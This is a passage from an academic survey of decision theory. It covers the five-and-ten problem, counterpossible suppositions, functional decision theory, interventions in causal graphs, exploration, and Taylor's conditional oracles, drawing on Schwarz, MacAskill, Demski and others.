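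Artificial agents that can read their own source code may satisfy the assumption. Kocurek thinks a person might too, after years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or after becoming convinced that she would follow some decision theory whatever it recommended.

For agents like that, Kocurek answers two worries. One is that impossible suppositions violate the laws of probability. If I suppose that A is both true and not true, I seem to give probability 1 to both A and "not A", but the two probabilities must add up to 1. Kocurek replies that "not" here means what it means in the agent's thought. The theorist who states the laws of probability uses the classical "not", and the agent's probabilities for A and "not A" in that sense can still add up to 1.

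The other worry is that we have methods for discovering causes but none for discovering which counterpossibles are true. Kocurek doubts that one ordering of worlds suits every purpose, and suggests that artificial agents might learn which orderings bring the most utility in typical situations. But an agent that began with an ordering on which the ten pays nothing would never take the ten and find out otherwise, which is the same trouble that spurious proofs cause. Kocurek prefers to look for reasonable reinterpretations of the antecedent that make it true and check whether they also make the consequent true. Which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on the context, and Kocurek concedes that in this sense the problem "lingers".

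### Supposing that one is another kind of agent

An agent may not have to suppose anything impossible. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks why the agent described by Yudkowsky and Soares should suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give, when it could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This supposition is contingent, because some possible agents do choose A. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that their agent is certain which theory it follows and holds this fixed under every supposition, but Schwarz finds no reason for this assumption in their paper.

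Schwarz's proposal avoids several difficulties he sees in impossible suppositions. Mathematicians accept "if A were the case, B would be the case" whenever they can derive B from A, and anything can be derived from a mathematical falsehood. On that reading, if the theory recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Schwarz also raised the worry about probability that Kocurek answers. An agent that is still sure of the axioms of arithmetic is sure of something that rules out its own supposition. The agent avoids this conflict if it instead supposes that it is a different kind of agent. According to Kocurek, this contingent reading is arguably enough for the recommendations that functional decision theorists want, such as taking one box in Newcomb's problem, though Schwarz rejects many of them.

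The proposal does let the values vary, and Schwarz's own examples show how easily they can. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, Twinky and her clone each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Schwarz observes that one could make an agent stay silent by building her to care about her clone's sentence as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, her own silence then makes the total two years instead of ten, and if the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. So when a selfish Twinky supposes that she is the kind of agent who stays silent, she may well imagine an unselfish one. Likewise, someone who supposes that she is the kind of agent who takes the five dollars may imagine one who likes five dollars better.

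This is harmless if the agent scores the imagined outcomes by her actual values, as Kocurek's formula for expected utility does. Selfish Twinky compares one year for herself with five, assuming that her clone is the same kind of agent. An agent with the usual values still scores the notes at 5 and 10.

Fixing the scores is not enough when something in the world responds to the agent's values. The hunter in Demski's example destroys every robot that likes smoking. Suppose again that exactly those robots smoke. A robot that supposes it is the kind that smokes must then also suppose that it likes smoking and that the hunter will destroy it. So a robot that likes smoking will abstain even if it scores every outcome by its actual tastes, just as it does when it conditions on its act. The supposition has changed the probability that the robot likes smoking, which violates the independence requirement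 for an agent unsure of its values.

The agent can close this gap by considering only agents that share its values and situation but choose by a different rule. Such agents are possible, so this keeps the main advantage of Schwarz's proposal. But an agent that values the notes at 5 and 10, knows what they are and still takes the five does not maximise utility, so it runs a different program from the real agent. A predictor who had read the real agent's code would have predicted that the real agent takes the ten. The agent must therefore also decide whether its predictors and copies change along with its rule, and supposing that it is another kind of agent does not settle this.

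## Setting the choice by intervention while the values stay fixed

An agent that imagines choosing differently must decide what else changes along with the choice. A causal graph makes that decision explicit. Its points, called nodes, stand for variables, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first helps to cause the second. For the two notes, the simplest graph is a chain:

values → choice → outcome

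The values determine the choice by the rule "take whichever note is worth more", and the outcome is the money the agent ends up with. We intervene on the choice as Gallow does on the one-dollar bet. We delete the arrow into it, set it to "five", and recompute only the variables we can reach from it by following arrows.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this calculus, writes the intervention as do(choice = five). No arrow leads from the choice back to the values, so P(U = *u* given do(choice = five)) = P(U = *u*), and the independence requirement holds by construction. For the agent with uncertain values, this gives the earlier figures of 5.05 and 9.95, whereas conditioning on the choice uses it as evidence about the values and gives a tie. An agent can also intervene on a choice it is certain not to make, because the calculation doesn't divide by the probability of that choice.

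*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) distinguishes the two older theories by what their agents maximise. An evidential agent maximises E(V given *a*) and a causal agent maximises E(V given do(*a*)), where V is the utility of the outcome and E is expected value.

The guarantee holds only if whoever draws the graph leaves out any path from the choice to the values and treats the choice as a single node. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, point out that an accurate model of a machine contains transistors but no node labelled "the agent's action". Someone has to decide which part of the model counts as the action, which is hard if the agent runs on several machines at once.

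### An act without a motive

Once we cut the arrow from the values to the choice, the imagined agent has no reason for what it does. Schwarz, who defends causal decision theory, worries about this in *Why would you do that?* (2019). Suppose that someone is afraid of heights and sensibly stays away from a cliff edge. If we imagine her walking to the edge with her fear unchanged, something must have gone wrong in her brain. She would presumably turn straight round and look for a doctor, so the imagined case doesn't tell her what she wanted to know about walking to the edge.

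If we instead give her desires that fit the act, she is no longer afraid. Standing at the edge without fear may well be better than staying away afraid, so the theory would wrongly imply that she should go. Schwarz's other example is Professor Procrastinate, who turns down a request for a review because he knows he would never finish it. If we imagine that he accepts and has good reason to, we may be imagining a more dutiful man who does finish, and the theory would wrongly imply that he should accept. Schwarz adds that if the imagined desires always fit the imagined act, nobody could choose badly.

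The independence requirement rules out new desires, so it leaves us with the malfunction. The trouble arises because, in the graph, the walker's fear has an arrow to each of her choices, and we cut only the arrow to the first. Similarly, an agent that we imagine holding the five still prefers the ten and would swap if it could. If the choice is final, that preference doesn't affect the payoff.

A commenter on Schwarz's post suggested also holding fixed that people choose for reasons that keep motivating them until they finish the act. On that assumption, the walker reaches the edge. Schwarz asked what she would be thinking if she had no reason to go there. Either she would notice her bizarre mistake, or she would have lost the ability to reflect on her choices. This seems to be a real difficulty when the agent's state of mind is part of the outcome, but a small one when only money is at stake.

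### Intervening on the decision function

Intervening on the act leaves the agent's copies and predictors unchanged, so a causal agent defects against its twin in a prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares instead treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, a fixed set of rules that takes beliefs and goals and returns an act, and they intervene on that output.

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if nothing causally connects them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours do not subjunctively depend on each other, since one would still be pink if the other had been green. Soares and Levinstein, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe the link between the displays as logical rather than causal, and they preserve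 it even in counterfactual cases. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe writes down what a calculator shows, her notes depend on its output both causally and subjunctively.

The agent's graph therefore contains a node for the output of its own decision function, with arrows to its act and to every copy or prediction that depends on the function. It picks the act *a* with the highest

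E(V given do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)),

where P is the agent's probabilities, G is the graph and *x* is what it has observed. The agent can have a node for its own output without knowing what the output is.

The score V is one of the function's inputs, so the name of the node already specifies the agent's values. Yudkowsky and Soares use this in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes a love of smoking and, usually, a fatal cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An agent with the lesion values smoking at $1,000, and an agent without it at −$1. The agent cannot tell which of the two utility functions she has, so her graph contains a decision-function node for each, and the lesion determines which node controls her act.

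Suppose she has the lesion. She intervenes on the node for the utility function that favors smoking. The lesion is not downstream of that node, so its probability *p* is the same whether she sets the node to "smoke" or "refrain". Smoking comes out better by *p* × $1,000, where *p* is also the chance that this node controls her act and $1,000 is what smoking is worth, so she smokes. She learns nothing new about her values by supposing either choice. Yudkowsky and Soares still think the problem is contrived because it requires an agent that does not know its own desires, and they recommend that philosophers abandon it.

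They also consider an agent that supposes it has a different decision function, much like the agent that supposes it is another kind of agent. It goes through a list of other functions, works out how much it would get with each, and imitates the best. In Newcomb's problem, this still requires a counterlogical supposition. The predictor has predicted the output of the agent's real function, so to keep the prediction consistent with the act, the agent must imagine that all predictors of the real function predict as if that function behaved like the substitute.

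### The missing rule

Soares and Fallenstein had already tried to draw graphs of this kind. In their graph of the prisoner's dilemma between copies, a single "logical node" for the shared algorithm has arrows to both players' acts.

Two obstacles stopped them. The first is constructing the graph from a description of the world, which requires finding every copy of the agent, however well disguised. Partial copies are harder still. Suppose an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs from before, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. But the agent gets these figures only if its graph shows that the opponent's act depends on both the agent's algorithm and a source of chance.

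The other obstacle is specifying which logical facts change when the agent's output changes. The output of an algorithm defined as "do what the agent does" clearly changes too. Soares and Fallenstein could not say what happens to an algorithm that correlates with the agent's without referring to it, or to one that relies on a rough model of the agent.

Functional decision theory does not remove either obstacle. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that updates the agent's beliefs on any logical sentence, true or false, but they do not know how to define one, so they assume the agent is given the right graph. Pearl worked out how to infer causes from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory. Schwarz complains that they never explain how to compute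 probabilities under the supposition.

They offer some reassurance about counterlogical reasoning. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an open conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. The agent also needs only a few counterlogicals, such as how a prediction of its act would change if its decision function had a different output.

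In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) objects that when he imagines that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he imagines a world with radically different laws of nature, because those laws rest on mathematics. That world might have no atoms, and nothing in it would be worth having. A graph avoids this result, since the change spreads only along the arrows and none of them leads to the atoms. But the answer then depends entirely on the graph, and we have no independent test of whether the graph is right. Demski, who commented on a draft of the essay, replied that causal decision theory also starts from a graph that someone has to supply. Demski conceded that a method for learning causal graphs may seem much more plausible than one for learning logical graphs, but doubted that causal graphs would always be easier to learn. A robot that plays repeatedly against an exact simulation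 of itself might find it easier to infer that it controls the simulation than that the two run on separate computers.

### Three cuts when the predictor reads the agent's values

Where the cut is made matters most when something in the world responds to the agent's values. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem can read the agent's utility function. A simulating predictor runs the agent's decision function on those values to see what it returns. A statistical predictor only looks up what people with such values have done before, without running the function. Each predictor is right 99 times in 100.

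In both versions, arrows run from the values to the decision function's output, and from that output to the act. Another arrow runs to the forecast, from the output if the predictor is simulating or directly from the values if it is statistical.

The agent cares only about money, and *q* is its probability that the opaque box is full. To intervene on its values, it imagines having values that would lead it to each act. For example, it would take only the opaque box if it were willing to pay $2,000 to avoid touching the transparent one, and it would take both if it were willing to pay $2 million for the pleasure of clearing the table. For now, the agent still scores every result by its actual values, in dollars.

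| Where the agent cuts | Values fixed? | Act | Simulating predictor | Statistical predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the act | Yes | One box | 1,000,000*q* | 1,000,000*q* |
| | | Both boxes | 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 | 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 |
| At the decision function | Yes | One box | 990,000 | 1,000,000*q* |
| | | Both boxes | 11,000 | 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 |
| At the values | No | One box | 990,000 | 990,000 |
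| | | Both boxes | 11,000 | 11,000 |

Causal decision theorists want the agent to take both boxes, and intervening on the act always gives this result. Functional decision theorists want the agent to take one box when the predictor simulates it, and intervening on the decision function gives this result while the values stay fixed. Someone who wants the agent to take one box against the statistical predictor as well has to intervene on the values, which violates the independence requirement.

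Intervening on the values is also risky, because it can recreate the informal five-and-ten problem. If the agent scored each act by the values it had imagined for that act, taking the opaque box would still score 990,000, but taking both boxes would score 11,000 + 2,000,000 = 2,011,000. An agent that wants only money would then take both boxes because an agent with different values would enjoy doing so.

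No cleverer supposition would help against the statistical predictor. If supposing an act leaves alone the link between values and box, then

P(full if *a*) = Σ P(full given U = *u*) × P(U = *u* if *a*),

where the sum runs over the possible utility functions. Under the independence requirement, the last factor is P(U = *u*) for either act. The box is then equally likely to be full whatever the agent supposes it does, and taking both is better by $1,000. An evidential agent that already knows its values gets the same answer by the tickle defence.

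MacAskill objects that a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, or might have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour, expecting the agent to take it. He thinks most ways of predicting people do not involve running their algorithm, so functional decision theory would recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the intuition in favour of taking one was supposed to motivate the theory. Several readers replied that taking both is correct in the Scottish case, because the choice does not change the agent's nationality. Demski had some sympathy with MacAskill but suggested that the agent's choice might still matter a little. If a tenth of Scots take both boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children, an agent who also read it could suppose that the others would have chosen differently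 if the agent had.

MacAskill also objects that predictors come in degrees. We could turn a mere cause of one-boxing into a simulating predictor by tiny steps, and at some step the advice would suddenly flip. Readers replied that decisions often flip suddenly, for instance when one hotel's price gradually rises above another's. This reply works only if the values of the two options also change gradually. They do if the agent is unsure which kind of predictor it faces. With probability *r* that the predictor simulates the agent, taking one box is better by 979,000*r* − 1,000(1 − *r*), which is positive once *r* exceeds about 0.001. But if there is a sharp fact about whether the predictor runs the agent's function, and the agent knows it, the values still jump.

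A correspondent in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) suggests that the schools may not disagree about how to decide. On this view, people go wrong because they cannot correctly formalise problems that contain very good predictors. Once they learn to do so by intervening on the agent's output, standard methods can find the right answer. The table partly fits this view, since all three cuts use the same calculus. But a causal decision theorist who understands the functional graph will still object that the agent cannot now affect what is in the box.

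### When the cut changes what the agent can see

Intervening on the decision function can vary facts the agent can already see. In MacAskill's example, the agent must choose between two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in Left because it predicted that the agent would take Right, and it wrote the agent a note explaining this.

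Functional decision theory recommends Left because, if the agent's function returned "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and there would be no bomb. The agent's values stay the same, but it imagines that a danger it can see is absent, just as the woman on Gallow's roof imagines a net. The cases differ because the predictor responded to the agent's function, whereas no one would have responded to the woman's choice to jump by putting up a net.

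MacAskill thinks that an agent certain of the outcome of each act should take the better one, and that a theory which denies this has a serious problem. Demski replies that we should judge the choice by the probabilities that held before the agent saw the boxes. An agent disposed to take Left saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, and MacAskill describes the exception. That is a good reason to want to be such an agent, but less clearly a reason for someone who can already see the bomb to take Left. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) compares the dispute to the old question of whether to pay a blackmailer, and argues that decision theory merges into game theory whenever predictors forecast what an agent would do in situations that may never arise.

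### A copy with one fixed output

One can also intervene on a program by rewriting it, as in the earlier proposal that the agent consider altered copies of itself. A construction called CounterfactuallyDoing combines such copies with a proof search. In readable form, it is:

```
CounterfactuallyDoing(old_agent, situation, choice):
    build a new agent that
        returns choice in this situation
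        runs old_agent's code in any other situation

agent(self, situation):
    search for proofs of sentences of the form
        "universe(CounterfactuallyDoing(self, situation, 5)) = x and
         universe(CounterfactuallyDoing(self, situation, 10)) = y"
    if the search finds a proof with x > y:  return 5
    otherwise:                               return 10

universe(actor):
    return the value of the note that actor takes
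```

This agent searches for proofs and has the same default as the agent that took the five, but the sentences it tries to prove contain no "if". They are equations about two programs, one that takes the five and one that takes the ten. The equations are true only for *x* = 5 and *y* = 10, which can be proved in arithmetic by running the two programs, both very short.

The argument from Löb's theorem now fails. Let P be the sentence with *x* = 5 and *y* = 0. If P were provable, the agent would take the five, as before. But this would not make P true, because its second half is about a copy that takes the ten and gets 10. Arithmetic refutes P, so a sound search never finds a proof of it, and the agent takes the ten. In other situations an altered copy runs the original code with the original values, so it could change course at its next decision, like Schwarz's walker.

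One reader replied that the construction is basically causal decision theory, with the altered copy in place of Pearl's do-operator, and doubted that it would handle the harder problems that others had designed proof-searching agents to solve. The author answered that the aim was only to make the simplest decisions work, and that the construction seemed compatible with any decision theory.

The author's answer is partly right, because the universe program determines where the cut falls. Suppose the universe includes a predictor whose code calls `actor` to make its forecast. When the agent considers a copy that takes one box, the predictor runs that copy too and fills the box. Taking one box therefore yields a million, and the agent does so. If the universe instead contains a separate listing of the original agent's code, the forecast does not change, and the agent takes both boxes. So the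 construction can cut at the act or at the decision function. It doesn't provide a way to find the separate listings and connect them to the agent, which is the first obstacle Soares and Fallenstein met.

The author concedes one failure, in a prisoner's dilemma where each player can read the other's source code. Suppose the other player cooperates only if its own cooperation is what makes the agent cooperate. The agent first considers a copy that always cooperates. The other player sees that this copy would cooperate in any case, so it defects, and the agent gets 0. The agent then considers a copy that always defects. The other player defects again, and the agent gets 1. The agent therefore defects, although an agent that cooperated in response to the other's cooperation could have had 2.

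A copy with a fixed output is committed to its choice, whereas the real agent reaches its choice by reasoning, and a player who reads source code can tell the difference. The author accepts that the construction ignores this difference, but argues that it cannot matter where nobody can see the code. The construction also works against some opponents that do see the code. FairBot can prove that a copy that always cooperates will cooperate, so the agent sees a payoff of 2 for cooperating with FairBot and 1 for defecting, and it cooperates.

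### Which processes compute the function?

To intervene on a decision function everywhere it is computed, we must know which systems compute it, and MacAskill denies that there is a fact of the matter. He imagines a foreign calculator exactly like ours, except that it shows a minus sign when ours doesn't and omits it when ours does. If the sign means the same thing to the foreigners as it does to us, their calculator computes the sum and reports its negative. If they use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the same sum as ours and displays it in a different notation. We can't determine which it does from the inside of the machine.

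The same goes for a predictor that simulates the agent. Whether the simulation ran the agent's function depends on how its symbols are interpreted, and the agent should take one box if it did and both if it didn't. MacAskill adds that on almost all accounts of physical computation, a single process runs very many algorithms at once. If some part of the American economy happened to match the agent's function, the agent would have to suppose that the economy changed along with its choice of boxes.

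One reader answered that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a fixed rule translates one's outputs into the other's, so we need not ask whether their algorithms are really "the same". If the agent says "one box" and its simulation says "une boîte", the translation that matters for Newcomb's problem is obvious. This answer works for the calculators, because flipping the sign translates every output, but it is less helpful for the economy. A complicated enough translation could match a great many processes to the agent's function, so the reply works only if there is some limit on which translations count. Demski agrees that a successful account must not let the economy vary with the agent's choice, and calls this one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

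Demski also argues that we need facts about computation for other purposes, such as deciding whether an organism is suffering, which seems to depend on which computations are taking place in it. This argument will persuade only those who already hold a computational view of the mind. Demski also suggests treating logical counterfactuals as subjective, as Bayesians treat probabilities. An agent could then use its own judgement about what counts as a copy, although two reasonable agents might disagree about whether to take one box.

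Attempts to do without logical counterfactuals face the same problem. The forum post *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals* starts from the ambiguity of "I" in the question "what would happen if I took this action?" A critic asked its author which structures count as computing a given function. The author had no general answer but denied having introduced the difficulty, arguing that an agent following functional decision theory would also have to recognise its decision function if someone ran it inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells whose simple rules can carry out any computation.

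In 2026 the dispute turned to whether functional decision theory can be made precise. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued that the theory is not mathematically well defined, because logical counterfactuals are not and never can be. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) defends the theory's recommendations, but its author says they know too little about the research on logical counterfactuals to answer that charge. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* grants that the theory may be underdefined and sketches a version meant to avoid the problems that MacAskill and Schwarz found. Its author, a published decision theorist, believes that well-defined variants can do what the original was meant to do.

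## Leaving the choice undecided for the agent itself

A person who has not decided between the two notes can suppose that she takes either one without supposing anything she knows to be impossible. Several writers have tried to give agents the same freedom by keeping them from becoming certain of what they will do. If this works, an agent can compare its options with ordinary probabilities or logic and needs no account of impossible suppositions.

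If an agent is certain it will take the five, conditioning on taking the ten gives 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent may assign any value to taking the ten. If it assigns $1, it takes the five, and nothing corrects the $1. Jessica Taylor points out in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (EDT stands for evidential decision theory) that this state is extremely unstable. If the agent gave taking the ten a probability of even one in a billion, the division would be defined and would give the right answer of $10.

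One could also stop defining conditional probabilities as ratios. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek argues that the probability of any claim given itself should be 1, even if the claim has no probability of its own, and he prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic. An agent could then hold that if it takes the ten, it gets $10, but it could just as well hold that if it takes the five, it values $5 above $10.

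### Should a deliberating agent predict its own act?

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a model of an agent's decision should give her options no probabilities at all:

1. How much an agent likes an act depends on what she thinks it will lead to and how much she likes those results.
2. She chooses the act she likes most, however probable or improbable that choice is.
3. So nobody could work out the probabilities of her acts from her choices or preferences.
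4. A model of decision should contain only what shows itself in choices and preferences.
5. So it should contain no probabilities for her own acts.

Spohn also had an argument from betting, which Rabinowicz reconstructs in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* We can usually infer a person's probability for an event from the odds at which she would bet on it. But suppose our agent can bet that she will take the five. A bet that costs $1 and pays $7 raises the value of taking the five by $6, to $11, so she buys the bet and takes the five. Half of that bet, at the same odds, adds only $3, so she refuses it. Whether she bets depends on the amount she would gain and not on the odds, so no odds can count as her probability.

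Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, also starts from betting but takes a different route:

1. Suppose an agent prefers the ten, and someone offers her a bet that pays $1 if she takes it.
2. She should be willing to pay any price below $1, because she can take the ten and be sure of winning.
3. If her betting rate is her probability, she is certain that she will take the ten.
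4. While she deliberates, each of her options must be compatible with everything she fully believes.
5. So taking the five is not one of her options, and the principles of rational choice have nothing left to rule out.

Levi does not claim that such an agent contradicts herself. She may have probabilities for her acts, but they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation. The worry resembles the five-and-ten problem, since an agent who is sure that she will choose well has nothing to compare her choice with.

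Rabinowicz objects to step 2. An agent with any doubt about whether she will go on to take the ten may not want to pay $1 for a bet that can at best return her dollar. Levi answers that buying the bet and taking the ten is a single option in this scenario, so the doubt cannot arise. Hájek rejects the link between probabilities and betting rates. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so. A bet on one's own choice similarly affects that choice.

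Hájek also argues that an agent can be certain of choosing rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational. If she saw the answer at once, she would not need to deliberate. This is a good reply for people, but it doesn't help a program that can quickly work out its own output. Hájek also takes up James Joyce's 2002 reply to Levi, that an agent's own will gives her evidence about her act that an onlooker lacks. It would therefore be odd if the onlooker could assign a probability to her act and she could not.

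The two sides disagree about whether an agent may predict her act, but her mistake can lie in inferring her values from it. The agent in the earlier example has unusual values with probability 0.01 and takes the five exactly when she has them. According to Spohn and Levi, she should have no probability for taking the five. Hájek shows that if an agent has no probability for an act, she must also lack probabilities for other things. In his example, he is choosing between Italy and Iraq for a holiday, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he can have none for her worrying. By the same reasoning, our agent can have no probability for having unusual values, but the independence requirement is that this probability stay fixed at 0.01.

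Yet she can keep the inference. Rabinowicz argues that an agent without probabilities for her acts can still have probabilities for other things given each act. For example, she could be certain that she has the unusual values given that she takes the five, and the two notes then tie at 10 as before.

Rabinowicz also notes that conditional probabilities in both directions can fix the probability of an act. Suppose the agent knows that she picks the wrong note one time in ten, whatever her values. Suppose she also gives the unusual values a probability of 1/12 if she takes the five and about 0.001 if she takes the ten. These figures imply that she takes the five with probability 0.108. Under the thesis, she can therefore make the inference from her act to her values, but she can't combine it with knowledge of how reliably she acts on those values. Joyce and Hájek allow both, and an intention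 to take the five would then be evidence of unusual values.

A rule against using predictions of one's own act would come closer to what the agent needs than a rule against having them. Rabinowicz considers a mind with separate modules for belief and choice, in which such predictions exist but play no part in the choice. Vavova, replying to Hájek, also describes the disputed view as a ban on taking these predictions into account. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes a prediction, which rests on evidence of what is likely, from a decision, which gives a person a view of her future based on her reasons for acting. Someone who decides in this way considers the reasons for taking the five, and the fact that taking it would reveal odd tastes is not one of them. To meet the independence requirement, the ban would still have to cover conclusions drawn from supposing an act, as well as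 predictions of it.

### A small chance of every act

An agent can avoid certainty about its choice by sometimes acting at random, which researchers call exploration. If it tosses a coin between the notes in 2% of cases, it takes each note at random 1% of the time, so it never has to divide by zero.

An accidental act also gives no evidence about the agent's values. If the agent with uncertain values supposes that the coin made it take the five, its probability for the unusual values stays at 0.01, and it values the five at 5.05 and the ten at 9.95, as independence requires. If it supposes only that it takes the five, it considers the usual and unusual values equally likely, so its expected value for the five is 7.50, but it takes the ten in both cases.

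The drawback is that an accidental act may have consequences that a deliberate one would not. Demski's post *Troll Bridge* describes a troll who can blow up a bridge while an agent is crossing it. In one version, the troll does so whenever the agent crosses by accident. Suppose a safe crossing is worth 10, an explosion −10 and staying put 0, and the agent decides by coin toss in 2% of rounds.

| What the agent does when it does not toss the coin | Average payoff when it crosses | Average payoff when it stays |
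|---|---|---|
| It stays | −10 | 0 |
| It crosses | 9.80 | 0 |

The agent that stays crosses only by accident, so all its crossings end in an explosion. It learns that crossing is worth −10, although a deliberate crossing would be worth 10. Only about one in a hundred of the other agent's crossings is accidental, so few of them explode and it keeps crossing. An agent's initial beliefs determine which of the two it becomes. Demski does not blame the agent that stays, because a person would also not put a hand back into a fire that had burned it every time.

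Exploration also has a more obvious danger. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski points out that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world. Demski would prefer an agent that experiments only when the information is worth the risk, but such an agent may again become certain that it won't take some actions.

### Conditional oracles

Taylor's construction is meant to give the agent the benefit of accidents without the accidents ever happening. It uses a conditional oracle, an imaginary box that answers questions about the conditional probabilities of what programs do, including programs that consult the box. The agent asks whether it is more likely to succeed if it takes the $10 or if it takes the $5, and acts on the answer. Success is all or nothing, so getting $10 counts as success and getting $5 as failure.

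1. Start with a box whose answers are slightly random, so that every possible set of answers has some chance. The agent then takes each note with some positive probability.
2. Work out the correct answers to questions about a world that contains this box. The probability of success is 1 if the agent takes the ten and 0 if it takes the five, and both figures are well defined. The correct answer therefore favours the ten.
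3. Repeat this with less and less randomness. The correct answer favours the ten every time, so it also does so in the limit.
4. Accept only boxes that describe their own world correctly and that one can reach as a limit in this way.

Taylor proves that such a box always exists and that an agent using one takes the ten with probability 1. Without the condition about limits, a box could describe its world correctly even if the agent always took the five, because any answer about the ten would count as correct. Taylor compares the method to "trembling hand" equilibrium in game theory, which keeps only the outcomes that still hold when players make very rare mistakes.

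In the nearby worlds where the agent takes the five, the box has given a wrong answer, and the agent's program and the worth of the notes are unchanged. The independence requirement therefore holds, but only because Taylor put the randomness in the box and not in the agent's values.

Taylor later realised that slips can do harm even if they never happen. To handle three options, the construction splits the agent into two agents that share a payoff. The first can take 0 or pass control to the second, which can take 1/2 or 1. In one outcome the theory permits, the first passes control and the second takes 1/2. The second avoids the 1 because, in the slightly random worlds leading up to this outcome, the first is more likely to take 0 when the second would take 1. If the first did so in 60% of those cases, choosing 1 would be worth only 0.4, less than the 1/2 from the other option. In the limit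 the first agent never takes 0, but the second still takes 1/2 when it could have had 1.

### Uncertainty about the act, or about the program

Taylor has also proposed two alternatives to counterlogicals. Both start from a robot that reads its source code, A, and then takes the ten. The robot later works out that A always returns "ten" given what the robot had observed, but it still wants to say that it could have taken the five.

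One alternative, which Taylor calls counterfactual nonrealism, holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken the five. Before it chooses, the robot does not know what it will do, so it can use material conditionals such as "if I take the five, I get five dollars" and pick the act with the best guaranteed result. Once it knows that it took the ten, every conditional about taking the five is trivially true, but it no longer needs them. One drawback is that an observer who can already work out the robot's act has no useful conditionals for judging its choice. The robot may also learn its act too early and be misled by a spurious proof, so it probably still needs the chicken rule.

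Nonrealism keeps the utility function fixed if it is part of the code, because the robot never imagines running another program. But this holds only until the robot works out its act, because the trivially true conditionals then include false-sounding ones about its values.

The other alternative makes the source code depend on the policy, which is the complete rule for what the robot does after each thing it might observe. One program cannot produce two policies, so if the robot had taken the five, it would have been running some other program, B, and would have seen B when it read its code. This supposition is consistent. Taylor thinks it also makes the chicken rule unnecessary, because a proof that A returns "ten" does not apply to a robot that runs B.

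Taylor accepts that program B may contain a different utility function. In a discussion with Demski, Taylor distinguished the utility function an agent uses to decide from the one its behaviour as a whole would reveal. The agent scores its options by the first. But when it supposes that it takes the five, it must also suppose that its behaviour serves other values or that it does not maximise anything. Taylor finds both easier to imagine than a maximiser with the usual values that picks the smaller note. The scores stay fixed, but the act still changes what the agent believes about itself, which matters if a predictor or a hunter responds to its values. Taylor expected the approach to share a lot with evidential decision theory.

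Demski objected that the most plausible world in which the program takes the five may be very unlike ours. Suppose the robot has faced the two notes many times and has always done better with the ten. A program that still took the five might belong to a world where this choice is rare and the five usually pays 100. The robot would then take the five because of what it pays in that world. A reader suggested making B an exact copy of A with one exception for this situation, and Taylor agreed that this was one way to do it. This keeps the utility function the same, but B is then the altered copy again, which went wrong when another player could read its code.

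### Forgetting that one maximises

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong makes the options consistent by taking information away. If an agent knows everything about itself and its surroundings, only one act fits what it knows. Leong therefore proposes that the agent erase facts about itself until several acts fit, and pick the best of them.

When choosing between the two notes, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the five with some probability *p* and the ten otherwise. Its expected payoff is 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 5*p*, which is highest when *p* is 0, so it takes the ten without exploring and without supposing anything contradictory.

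Leong distinguishes between judging a choice from outside a decision problem and judging it from within. An observer outside the problem can ask which choice maximises utility. An agent within the problem that knows it is a maximiser has to ask which choice maximises utility for a maximiser, and unless two options tie, only one choice is consistent with being a maximiser. The observer's goals can differ from the agent's, so the observer can use the same utility function to judge every choice, however the imagined agent behaves. This satisfies the independence requirement.

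The agent must still forget the right fact. To treat taking the five as possible, it could forget its values, its situation or its rule for choosing. Leong has it forget the rule. If it forgot its values instead, it could imagine preferring five dollars, as in the informal five-and-ten problem. Leong's guide is to forget only what does not affect the outcome, and whether the agent is a maximiser does not affect the payoff from taking a given note.

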